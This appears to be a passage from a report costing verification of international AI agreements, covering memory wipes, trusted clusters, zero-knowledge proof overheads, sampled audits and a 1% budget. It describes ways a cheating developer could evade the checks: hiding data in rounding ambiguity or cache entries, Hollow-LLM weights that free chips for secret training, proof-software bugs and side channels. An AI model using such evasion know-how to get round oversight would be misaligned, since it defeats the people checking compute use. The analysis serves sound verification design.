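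Lost flexibility could cost the owner more than the hardware does. Developers may want to use chips for training when fewer customers are online. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre would have used a tenth (an invented figure) of its chip-hours this way. If the limit left those hours idle, the owner would lose $850 million a year. A site that serves customers around the clock would lose almost nothing, so it makes sense to apply the limits there first.

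### Memory wipes

A memory wipe fills all of a rack's memory and storage with random data, then checks that the data is still there. If it is, no undeclared model or unfinished computation can have survived the wipe. The method needs little equipment, but the rack can't do useful work until the check is finished.

The time depends on how much the rack can store and how fast data can reach it. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Filling that over a 100-gigabit link takes 18 minutes, and reading it back takes another 18 minutes. A petabyte of drives would take 22 hours just to fill. Faster or additional links would shorten both times, but restarting the rack and reloading its models would add to them.

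If a wipe takes a rack out of use for a whole day, yearly wipes take up 0.27% of the rack's working time. Monthly wipes take up 3.3% and weekly ones 14%, which is more than any target researchers have set for verification as a whole. A verifier that wants frequent wipes would need to restrict them to fast memory or to a random selection of racks. Racks without large drives would also help, as long as they could load models quickly from elsewhere.

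### Security features built into chips

Many recent AI chips can encrypt the data they process and sign a statement of what software they are running. In principle, these features could replace some taps and re-runs, and using them would add almost nothing to the price of a chip that already has them. However, some chips would run more slowly, and others would have to be replaced early.

Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, pass encrypted data through an extra buffer, which slows transfers to and from the chip. Cankaya calls the slowdown measurable but gives no percentage. The total delay depends on how much of a job's time goes to these transfers. If they took twice as long, a job that spends 2% of its time on them would take 2% longer. Newer chips can encrypt without the buffer if the rest of the server supports it, but Cankaya doesn't expect fast encryption across a whole network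 of chips before Nvidia's Rubin generation.

If an agreement required the newest features, owners would have to replace working servers. Replacing them a year early would waste about $5.1 billion at Epoch AI's model data centre, as much as 30 years of the hypothetical verification bill. Waiting for the normal replacement cycle would avoid this loss but delay the agreement by several years.

A rival state may also refuse to trust the features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Inspecting designs and factories would add costs for chipmakers as well as developers, and those costs are hard to estimate. External taps avoid much of this cost, because each side can watch what the other's devices send.

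### The trusted cluster and its staff

The estimates for taps and storage leave out the trusted cluster, the secured site where the checks happen. If it had 1% of the chips at Colossus 1 and cost the same per chip, it would cost $93 million, about a hundred times as much as the edge taps. If each side insisted on its own full-size cluster, the price would double. Even with cheap taps, the whole system would be cheap only if the sample were small.

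The cluster also needs tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and inspected equipment, and a small site can't spread these costs over many machines. The monitored data centre needs some protection too. Cankaya suggests radio jamming and acoustic noise to block signals that don't travel through the cables, and considers both very cheap, but leaves the rest of the physical security to other work.

Guards can easily cost more than edge taps. Staffing one post day and night takes about five guards, so ten posts take 50. Assuming each guard costs $150,000 a year, all 50 would cost $7.5 million a year, while the yearly charge for the edge taps at Colossus 1 is about $200,000.

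The $20 million that the hypothetical bill allows for guards and technicians may well be too low. The American missile inspection post at Votkinsk cost roughly $25 million to $50 million a year at today's prices, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A team at a data centre might cost less per person, because Votkinsk was remote and its inspectors rotated often, but the team would also need engineers to maintain the taps and investigate failed checks.

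## What cryptographic proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace much of the trusted cluster, since the prover would produce them on its own machines, but they take a lot of compute. Estimates of the overhead multiple (k) range from about a hundred to more than a million, while re-execution on matching hardware has a k close to 1 for each party. The estimates vary largely because researchers count different things, so the highest ones are a poor guide to what a sampled audit would cost.

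### Why proving takes more work than computing

To prove a computation, the prover first rewrites it as a very long list of equations. The equations use a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. The prover then commits to the intermediate values and shows that they satisfy all the equations.

Many systems use a method called sumcheck for matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's computation. Sumcheck tests a claim about a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds, each with a random challenge that a false claim is very unlikely to pass. For functions that don't break down easily into additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

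A proof is short and usually quick to check, but producing it is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, one cause is that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. Another is that the prover must account for every intermediate value as well as the model's weights. Proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. The prover also has to commit to this data, and with one hash-based method, committing to and proving 1.1 gigabytes takes almost eight minutes on a high-end server processor.

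Training is harder to prove than inference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights), optimizer states and the random selection of data all substantially enlarge the set of equations.

### Overheads measured so far

Baker and colleagues estimate very roughly that proving a computation takes 500,000 times as much work as running it. The estimate appears to come from zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. They compared this with an ordinary speed of 668 tokens a second, at which the model would process about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds. This suggests that they treated each proof as covering one token, when it covers 2,048. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the overhead to about 260 times.

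That number is probably too low, because a chip can read a prompt much faster than 668 tokens a second. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. If an A100 runs at half its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the ordinary computation takes

2 × 13 billion × 2,048 / 156 trillion ≈ 0.34 seconds

and k is 803/0.34, or about 2,400. The table applies the same calculation to other systems, using 400 trillion useful operations a second for the H100 and four operations per parameter per token for fine-tuning with a small adapter.

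| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, 2,048 tokens (zkLLM, developers' figure) | 13 billion | one A100 | 803 seconds | 2,400 |
| Forward pass, 2,048 tokens (zkLLM, later test scaled up from one layer) | 7 billion | one A100 | 25.5 minutes | 8,300 |
| Main operations of a forward pass, 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | one A100 | 131 seconds | at least 1,500 |
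| Main operations of a forward pass, 512 tokens (zkLLMPoT) | 1.1–1.5 billion | one A100 | 41–59 seconds | at least 4,000–8,000 |
| Fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens (VeriLoRA) | 7 billion | one A100 | 253 seconds | 700 |
| One token of output (Attestable) | 31 billion | one H100 | 0.019 seconds | 120 |

The times are measurements, except in the scaled-up zkLLM test, but the values of k are estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The lowest value of k deserves the least confidence because it comes from a company blog post that wasn't peer reviewed.

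*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives different ratios for two of these systems: 249 to 341 for zkLLM and 5,000 to 11,100 for VeriLoRA. Both ratios seem to compare one layer of a model with the whole model. In the zkLLM test, proving a single layer took 47.8 seconds. A ratio of 249 implies that the ordinary computation took 0.19 seconds, which is about what an A100 needs for all 32 layers. The k of 300 in this report's first worked example is therefore probably too low for zkLLM. For VeriLoRA, the ratio of 11,100 implies an ordinary fine-tuning time of 0.023 seconds, but even at peak speed the chip would need four times that for the forward pass alone.

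The figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) are separate timings of the main operations, and a complete proof would take longer. The system proves what score a finished model gets on test sequences, which is much less than its description as a "proof of training" suggests. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the sequences. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof contains no evidence about how the developer trained the model.

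In informal experiments published in July 2026, proving one token from a tiny model took over a million times as long as generating it. This was partly because the proof reproduced the chip's floating-point arithmetic exactly, including rounding. Proving a version of the model converted to whole numbers was about ten times faster. But that version sometimes favours a different token from the original model, and the prover could use this ambiguity to smuggle out about 0.3 bits of information per token.

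Small models also do little computation over which to spread a proof's fixed overhead, and a modern chip can run them extremely fast. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into layers, proves each one separately and links the proofs with hashes. On an ordinary processor, proving one component of a GPT-2-sized layer took 6.3 seconds, about 26 times as long as computing it. Wang projects about 14 minutes for all twelve layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. This is an extrapolation from much narrower models, because Wang ran complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width. If the 14-minute proof covered 128 tokens, it would take about 4 million times as long as running the model on an A100 at half its peak speed (k ≈ 4 million).

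Based on the measurements, k is plausibly between several hundred and several thousand for models with billions of parameters. No published test has covered a frontier model, so 500,000 and 1,000,000 are still useful as pessimistic cases.

### The price of proving a whole training run

If proving a computation takes 500,000 times as much computing as running it (k = 500,000), proving all of a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion, nearly half of a year's world output. A larger run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 2.5 × 10^32 operations to prove. If the world has computing equivalent to 15 million H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the proof would occupy all of them for about 1,300 years.

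Full coverage would be too expensive even at much lower overheads. The cost of proving the $100 million run would fall to $240 billion with a k of 2,400 and to $12 billion with a k of 120. A 10% verification budget would require a k of 0.1, meaning that proving a calculation takes a tenth of the compute of doing it. Today's systems can't get below 1 because they redo the calculation in a finite field before they start on the commitments.

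Peigné and colleagues' single-digit target covers only the developer's extra cost during training. To meet it, they therefore need to limit how much of the run they prove, which they can do by sampling, as with re-execution.

### Auditing a fleet that serves customers

Cankaya has worked out a sampled audit of inference for the reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs and 17 billion requests a day. The prover produces a proof for each request drawn, and one proof covers a whole request in a single forward pass. At zkLLM's measured 803 GPU-seconds per proof, one GPU can produce

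86,400 / 803 ≈ 108 proofs a day

so 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, can produce about 10,800. By the 3/n rule, a day with no failed proofs rules out a violating share above 0.028%, although the verifier has checked only one request in 1.6 million. At Colossus 1's cost per chip, 100 GPUs would cost about $4.7 million.

The calculation implies a k of about 800, because the fleet spends roughly one GPU-second on each request. This is lower than the table's 2,400 mainly because the fleet's chips do less useful work per second than the table assumes, which is common when chips generate text for customers.

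Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Cankaya extends the audit to a model 100 times larger by assuming that the GPU time per proof grows with the square root of the model's size, so each proof takes ten times as long. Keeping the same daily bound then takes 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. If GPU time instead grows in proportion to the model's size, each proof takes 80,300 GPU-seconds, or about 22 hours on one GPU. The same 1,000 GPUs then produce only about 1,080 proofs a day.

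| Model | How cost grows | Proving GPUs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day | A clean day rules out a share above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | measured | 100 | 0.05% | 10,800 | 0.028% |
| 100 times larger | square root of size | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10,800 | 0.028% |
| 100 times larger | in proportion to size | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,080 | 0.28% |
| 100 times larger | in proportion to size | 10,000 | 5% | 10,800 | 0.028% |

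Some measurements suggest that proving time grows more slowly than model size. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a model about ten times larger took only two to three times as long to prove. Going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters lengthened VeriLoRA's proofs by 29%. Part of the work depends on the number of intermediate values, which usually grows more slowly than the number of weights. But the prover also has to process the weights, and this could account for most of the work in a model with more than a trillion of them. Since the measurements stop at 13 billion parameters, it is safer for a budget to assume that proving time grows in proportion to model size.

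Even then, running 1,080 proofs a day would take only half a percent of the fleet's compute. If a year of these proofs revealed no violations, the audit would rule out an average violating share above 0.0008%.

Long requests are a bigger problem for this audit. If requests averaged 100,000 tokens and proving time grew in proportion to length, each proof for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours. The original 100 GPUs would complete 220 a day, and a clean day would rule out only a share above 1.4%. Proofs could take even longer, because the computation that relates each token to all the others grows with the square of the length.

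### Does proving one token require proving its context?

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In 2026 researchers disagreed about how much this sequential process adds to the cost of a proof.

The July assessment that reported the million-fold overhead argued that sampling made it tolerable. A data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one token in every billion. A cheating prover could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught, enough to smuggle out only a few gigabytes. A contributor to Plan A replied, after talking to specialists in zero-knowledge proofs, that proving one token also meant proving every token in its context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, this would multiply the overhead by another 10,000, to ten billion-fold.

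The assessment's reply was that the prover could avoid most of this by using the model's cache. As a model reads and writes text, it saves intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. The prover could commit to all of these results. If the verifier then challenged one token, the prover would only have to show that the committed cache and the latest input gave the declared token and the declared new cache entries. Other random challenges would test whether the earlier entries were right.

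This removes the need to prove the whole context again, but a cheater could hide information in a false step's new cache entries as well as in its token. The author's rough estimate for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, was 30 kilobytes of entries per token. At that size, a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes, enough for many copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights. The prover would also have to store the caches or be able to reproduce them exactly.

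Another solution is to prove a whole request at once, so that the prover handles each token once instead of proving the context again for every new token. Cankaya's audit already assumes this. Systems built for it include DeepProve and zkAgent. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports DeepProve's proving times for a model with 270 million parameters and a 64-token prompt. Proving 32 generated tokens took 352 seconds, and proving 512 took 1,319 seconds, or 22 minutes. Proving the prompt alone took 270 seconds, so 512 separate proofs would have taken at least 38 hours.

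The extra factor of 10,000 is avoidable, so it shouldn't be applied to proofs that cover full requests. It also explains how Baker and colleagues' estimate could be right under one reading. If a system had to repeat an 803-second proof for every token it generated, k would be around 500,000 at their ordinary speed.

Proving whole requests has not yet worked at frontier scale. DeepProve used about 254 gigabytes of ordinary server memory for the 512-token test, and the researchers could not get it to produce a proof for a seven-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried. Attestable's figure for a much larger model would be encouraging if independent tests confirmed it.

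Chips also often use different software for reading a complete text than for generating it token by token, and differences in rounding can give slightly different results. A single forward pass may therefore not exactly reproduce what the customer received. Developers could rewrite the software so that both methods agree, but this would probably slow down all their inference, which would add to d.

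### Proving parts of a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 100,000 steps. The numbers in this example are invented, and k is the pessimistic 1,000,000. One step takes 5 × 10^21 operations, so proving it takes

5 × 10^21 × 1,000,000 = 5 × 10^27 operations

which is ten times the compute of the whole run. Proving even one complete step is out of the question.

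The prover could instead prove what happened to a single sequence of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With 100 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the original work is

6 × 100 billion × 4,096 ≈ 2.5 × 10^15 operations

and the proof takes a million times as many. A 1% budget is 5 × 10^24 operations, enough for about 2,000 such proofs. With a trillion active parameters it would be enough for only about 200.

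If the verifier chose 2,000 sequences at random and every proof succeeded, it could rule out a share of false sequences above 0.15%. But the run contains about 200 billion sequences, so 0.15% is still 300 million of them, as many as in 150 complete steps. The run would also leave several other things unproved:

- The developer might not have combined the gradients correctly. Each step adds up the gradients from about two million sequences, and a proof about one sequence doesn't cover the sum.
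- It might not have applied that sum to the weights, or it might have made an additional change.
- The next step might not have started from the weights that the previous one produced.
- The data centre might have done other training that appears nowhere in the records.

Proofs could cover the first three, but the developer would need to make more commitments. Storing every sequence's gradient separately, at two bytes per number, would take about 400 petabytes for a single training step. In practice the chips add gradients together as they go, so the developer would probably commit to subtotals from groups of chips. Proofs could not address the fourth, which concerns what the chips were used for the rest of the time.

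If the overhead k were as low as 1,000, close to what has been measured for fine-tuning, a 1% budget would cover either one complete step or about two million separate sequences. But those measurements come from a method that changes only a small adapter and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Full training changes every weight, so the prover has to calculate far more gradients and can't reuse its commitments to the weights from one step to the next.

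Evidence on full training comes from much smaller networks. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. Assuming an ordinary iteration takes 10 milliseconds, the proof would take 90,000 times as long (k = 90,000). They also cite certificates for privacy-protecting training that can take around 100 hours to produce, even for a standard set of tiny images.

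Committing can add more overhead than the sampled proofs, because the prover must commit to all its work, not just the sample. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a system that records values between blocks of a model during fine-tuning so that secure hardware can later re-run a sample. Recording slowed training by 11% to 36% across the models tested. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also took 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training samples. Even the smallest of these slowdowns would exceed a 10% overhead budget before the prover produced any proofs. Hashing data as it crosses the network could take this work off the AI chips, but no published design commits to a model's intermediate values this way.

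### Whether better hardware will lower the overhead

Researchers have published designs for specialised proving chips that they claim are tens to more than a thousand times faster than ordinary processors. Such chips would also raise fewer trust problems than dedicated verification chips, because a valid proof is convincing whatever machine produced it.

But most of these designs speed up only part of the process. One system made sumcheck almost eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because other parts then took most of the time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews twenty designs, only three of which were tested on a neural network. All three used image-recognition networks much simpler than a frontier language model.

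Software changes can also fail to make proving faster. The researchers made four changes to zkLLM that they expected to save time, including keeping data on the chip instead of moving it to disk. Some saved time and others added it, so the total proving time for one layer fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

Changing the models may help more. If developers ran their models in a whole-number format that suited the proof system, running them would already produce many of the values that the prover now has to recalculate. In the zkLLM tests, this recalculation took up to 44% of the proving time. Removing all of it would make proofs at most about 1.8 times as fast, which is useful but small next to a k in the thousands. It is also unclear whether frontier training would work as well in such a format, and the developer would bear any loss of quality.

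### Hidden designs and faulty proofs

Most proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, including the number and size of its layers, because the architecture determines the equations used in the proof. Baker and colleagues note this limitation in the system behind their estimate. Developers often treat these details as trade secrets, and a rival state could learn from them.

Researchers have built proofs that also hide the architecture of image-recognition networks and reveal only their approximate scale. No comparable cost measurement seems to exist for large language models. One option would be to pad every model to a common size so that all proofs looked alike. If a model were only half that size, the prover would do about twice the necessary work, and k would roughly double.

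A proof can also be valid and still mislead the verifier. In a Hollow-LLM attack, the prover keeps the declared architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof correctly shows that the committed weights produced the declared output, but the verifier might credit the prover with far more computing than it did. The prover could then use the spare chips for a secret training run. Testing for such weights would add to the cost of verification.

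The software that produces and checks proofs can have bugs. If programmers leave out a necessary equation, a prover may be able to prove a false claim with a proof that looks normal to the verifier. The version of zkLLM that the researchers tested had such a flaw. It didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. This version was research code, but a state that wanted to cheat would look for similar flaws.

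To guard against this, the parties could pay several teams to examine the software, or require proofs from two independently written systems. Requiring two proofs would roughly double the compute for each sampled item. The 13-billion-parameter audit would then use 0.1% of the fleet instead of 0.05%, which the parties could easily spare. For the model 100 times larger, assuming proportional growth and the stricter daily bound, the audit would use 10% instead of 5%.

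Large quantum computers could also make some proofs easier to forge. Wang acknowledges that NanoZK's security depends on a mathematical problem that such a computer could solve. Hash-based methods are likely to be safer, and in a test on one block of a language model, the hash-based method was also faster. It took 9.3 seconds, compared with about 14 seconds for the alternatives, though its proofs were seven times larger.

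## Which claims should get proofs and which cheaper checks

An agreement should probably use proofs sparingly. They take hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the work they cover, so nobody can prove everything a data centre does, but sampling has already dealt with most of that problem. The stronger reasons concern secrecy, exactness and immature software.

### Three views of proofs

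Most proposals for verifying AI agreements mention proofs but say they require too much computation. In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argued that proofs couldn't efficiently handle long series of updates to billion-parameter models, and proposed instead a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues estimated a 500,000-fold overhead in 2025, and the original text of *AI 2040: Plan A* repeated the warning.

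The July 2026 assessment, written by a non-specialist, argued that sampled proofs could already cover broad claims about inference, even at a million-fold overhead. Its author expected to be corrected, since nobody else seemed to think so, but the Plan A contributor partly conceded the point. The contributor had assumed that a prover must prove every token, when it would only have to answer random challenges afterwards. The contributor still had doubts about the cost of proving context and about bugs in proof software. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two older systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that already used sampling to prove randomly chosen parts of a training run.

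Cankaya would use secured clusters as plan A and keep proofs as plan B, to use "if and when they mature". Both plans rely on random sampling, so the cost of proving everything can't be the reason for waiting to use proofs.

The usual warning is correct that proving all of a developer's work would be too expensive, but the July assessment is probably correct that proving a sample is affordable. Cankaya's ordering still makes sense for an agreement signed soon, because no published test has covered a frontier model and at least one research system accepted proofs after someone had changed the weights.

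### Narrow claims and thin samples

A narrow claim covers little enough work that the prover can prove all of it, while a broad claim covers so much that the prover can prove only a sample. People often confuse the two because both involve few proofs.

Suppose a developer claims a score for a 13-billion-parameter model on a test of 10,000 questions. If each proof takes 803 GPU-seconds, as in the earlier inference audit, proving every answer takes about 2,200 GPU-hours. Those proofs settle the claim, barring a flaw in the proof system. The developer could instead use the same GPU-hours to prove 10,000 random requests out of the 17 billion that a large fleet answers in a day. Even if all the proofs succeeded, about 5 million of the day's requests could still be violations, as with any sample of that size in which no violations are found.

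A narrow claim costs as much to prove as a broad one, so a limited compute budget is no reason to prefer narrow claims. The budget limits the number of proofs, and the parties must decide whether they can accept the doubt that remains. They probably can if the rule is that a data centre serves only approved models, because a state that wants to deploy a forbidden model widely gains little from a few million undetected requests. They can't if even one violation matters, as with help for a biological weapon.

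### When a proof is worth its cost

A proof is worth its cost when the secret is too valuable to place on any trusted cluster, the computation is small or can be sampled, and the parties can write down exactly what is to be proved. If any of these conditions fails, they should use a cheaper check.

The case for proofs is stronger for short secrets than for model weights, which are hard to steal through a small leak. Suppose that shielding limits hidden signals from the trusted cluster to a kilobit a second. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 250 years to leak. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds, and a customer's confidential prompt could take even less.

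*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that proofs of training don't hide one of these, the training procedure, because the public part of the proof encodes it. A developer worried about revealing its methods might therefore prefer the cluster, despite its leaks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would keep the specification of the training run private, but nobody has built it yet.

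A proof needs an exactly defined claim, which rules out many of the claims that governments care about most. A prover can prove that weights with a certain hash produced a certain answer, but not that a model is safe, because no equation defines safety. It could prove that a screening program gave the model a passing grade, but the program might be wrong.

### Applying the rule to five claims

| Claim | Can the parties state it exactly? | Is a sample enough? | Main check for now | Use of proofs |
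|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute stayed under a cap | yes, for a declared run | yes, if the record is complete | count of training steps, sampled re-execution | later, if designs for whole runs work |
| The deployed model is the approved one | yes | yes | sampled re-execution | for requests too sensitive for the cluster |
| The developer ran an evaluation on that model | yes | no need, since the work is small | test inside the trusted cluster | full proof, as soon as the software is reliable |
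| The developer did not use forbidden data | only for listed files or passages | no | scan of all the data inside the cluster | searches for listed items |
| No undeclared training took place | no usable statement | no | taps, traffic limits, chip counts | none directly |

Evaluations are the best candidates for proofs. For a model 100 times larger than the 13-billion-parameter one, 10,000 proofs would take about 223,000 GPU-hours if the compute per proof grows in proportion to model size. That would cost roughly $270,000 at about $1.20 per GPU-hour, a rate derived from Colossus 1's price per chip and Epoch AI's ratio of yearly cost to purchase price. A developer could easily pay this before releasing a major model. Proofs for tests in which the model works on long tasks would cost much more, at least $13 million if each test used 100,000 tokens.

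A proved evaluation also has limits that more spending won't remove. The prover must see the questions to construct the proof, so the verifier can't keep them secret for the next test. A trusted cluster might be able to hide them. Neither method shows that the test brought out the model's full abilities.

For the deployed model, both sides can agree on a hash of the approved weights, then check a random sample of answers to see whether those weights produced them. This check requires no judgement, although deciding which models to approve does. Re-execution is the natural default because it has much lower overhead than a proof. Activation fingerprints, which compare values from inside the model, have even less overhead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that they provide only statistical evidence, so they are more useful for finding suspicious requests than for settling a dispute.

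The hard part of checking a compute cap is showing that the declared run includes everything that went into the model. Calculating the declared run's compute is simple for an ordinary dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The compute follows from the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the developer can commit to both. But the developer could, for example, have started from weights that it had already trained in secret. To prevent this, the parties could require starting weights generated from an agreed random seed. The trusted cluster can regenerate these weights with little compute.

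Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want proofs to enforce such a cap throughout a run. Their design begins with a genesis proof, which ties the run to the architecture, data and starting weights that the developer committed to in advance. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer reruns it on its own chips and feeds the results into proof software, which checks that the results match the earlier hashes and then checks randomly chosen parts of the arithmetic. This should take much less work than proving every operation.

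They estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. Their current design also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Many leading models, including DeepSeek's V3 and Kimi K2, use mixture-of-experts, so a cap that depended on the design would miss a large part of frontier training. Sampled re-execution is a better basis for a cap until the design covers more.

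Forbidden data are harder to check for, because a single document may matter and a random sample would probably miss it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed data, such as whether any file matches a list of banned ones, and receive proofs of the answers. But a developer could evade an exact search by rewording the text, and the initial proof of training is unaffordable at frontier scale.

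A broader scan would use a classifier to judge every passage. With 100 million parameters, and two operations per parameter per token against six for training, it would need

(2 × 100 million) / (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 0.008%

of the compute for training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1. The trusted cluster could do that for the whole dataset. With a k of 1,000, proving the scan would take about 8% of the training compute, and small models tend to have higher overheads than that.

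### Why proofs can't rule out undeclared training

A proof covers only the work it describes, so a state could prove every declared request and training step while using other chips for a secret run.

Even a small gap in the record can leave room for a large run. In the data centre with 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier comparison of thresholds, 1% of the year's computing is enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and proofs for the other 99% would not rule it out. In theory, a prover could show that its declared work had used all the available computing power, but chips generating text often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity, so the prover would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations. The proofs would also not cover chips in a hidden data centre.

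Cheaper checks address the problem more directly because they restrict what undeclared work could achieve. One such check, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, limits traffic between groups of chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a site into small pods and throttling the traffic that leaves each one. The goal is to show either that no frontier training is taking place or that training a model at least ten times the size of today's largest would be too expensive to make sense. The claims in this company design brief need independent testing, but the aim is realistic because making a secret run too slow to be useful is nearly as good as detecting it.

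The verifier can also use the size of the inputs to distinguish training from customer requests. It can require the prover to be able to reproduce every output from approved weights and a small amount of other data. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Reproducing a training step for a trillion-parameter model also requires the current weights and optimizer state, which take up 10 terabytes or more. That is about five million times as much data, so a prover would have trouble passing off a training step as a customer's request.

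Finding hidden sites still depends on chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Proofs help only a little, by making it harder to declare work that never happened.

### Escalation

The parties can reduce costs further by applying cheap checks to everything and expensive ones only when those find a mismatch. Anthropic's newer classifiers already work this way.

Suppose that a cheap test on all traffic takes k₁ units of compute per unit of work and flags a share r₁. Re-execution of the flagged items has an overhead multiple of k₂, and a share r₂ of them still don't match. A proof, with a multiple of k₃, is then required for each of those. The expected overhead is

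k₁ + r₁ × k₂ + r₁ × r₂ × k₃

With invented but plausible rates, let the cheap test use 0.01% of compute and flag one request in 100,000, and let one re-run in 1,000 still fail. If k₂ is 10 and k₃ is 1,000, the total is

0.01% + 0.01% + 0.001% = 0.021%

For the fleet with 17 billion requests a day, that means 170,000 re-runs and 170 proofs. Proving all the flagged requests without re-running them first would take 1% of the fleet's compute, and re-running every request would take ten times the fleet's compute. If k₃ were a million, the 170 proofs alone would take 1%, so the overhead of proofs still matters even with escalation.

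Proofs are useful at this last stage because they can show which result is correct when the two sides' machines produce different ones. If each machine saves hashes as it works, the parties can compare the hashes from halfway through the computation, then from halfway through the part where the difference began, and so on. In a computation of a million steps, 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step that differs. The parties then need a proof of only that step, and neither has to run the step on a machine that the other controls.

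A proof won't settle every mismatch, though. If a memory fault changed the original answer, an honest prover can't prove that the approved model produced it any more than a cheater could, so investigators would have to look at other evidence, such as the chip's error history.

The bigger danger is a violation that passes the cheap test, because it would not trigger the expensive checks. The verifier should therefore also re-run a random sample of unflagged work. In this example, 10,000 such re-runs a day would raise the overhead by only 0.0006 percentage points.

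### A complete budget under a 1% ceiling

Epoch AI's model one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, so a 1% ceiling on verification spending allows $85 million a year. That ceiling is stricter than Cankaya's ideal of 1%, which covers only equipment. The site would have about 800,000 chips if its cost per chip matched Colossus 1's.

| Item | What it includes | Million dollars a year | Share of ceiling | Basis |
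|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | two complete sets | 2 | 2% | engineering estimate |
| Storage-link taps | equipment at 0.3% of the site's price | 27 | 32% | low end of an engineering estimate |
| Record storage | compact records, second copy, servers, checkpoints | 5 | 6% | assumption |
| Side-channel defences | enclosures, sensors, jamming | 9 | 11% | assumption |
| Re-execution | 0.1% of the site's compute | 8.5 | 10% | chosen sample |
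| Proofs | 0.05% of the site's compute | 4.3 | 5% | chosen sample |
| Staff | guards, technicians, investigators | 25 | 29% | low end of the cost of the post at Votkinsk |
| Reserve | investigations | 4.2 | 5% | remainder |
| **Total** | | **85** | **100%** | |

Half of the 800 re-execution chips could check about 3.4 million requests a day at a k of 10. Each year, the other half could check about 210 one-minute pieces of a 100,000-chip training run. If all of them passed, the verifier could rule out that more than 1.4% of the run's pieces were false. The 400 proving chips could produce about 430 proofs a day for the larger model, or prove the 10,000-question evaluation in 23 days. The reserve would cover nearly three weeks a year of re-execution at ten times the usual rate.

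Storage-link taps cost the most, but without them the verifier would have much less evidence about which models and datasets the chips load. At a site that only serves customers, the parties might accept traffic limits instead and save $27 million.

The budget is sufficient only because the records are compact. Storing every token with its formatting, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would require about €180 million of drives at a site this size, and their yearly charge would be about half of the ceiling.

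Side-channel defences, which stop the prover from getting data past the taps by radio, power lines or other physical signals, could alone cost more than the entire ceiling. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost. The table assumes 0.1% of the site's price, but at 1% the yearly charge would be $91 million. The budget also leaves out taps on the links between chips, which would add at least $18 million, and assumes that verification doesn't slow the site's normal work at all.

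A 1% budget is possible in theory, but it depends on several favourable assumptions and has very little slack. With a 10% ceiling, the parties could afford all the omitted equipment and a much larger staff.

### What would change the budget

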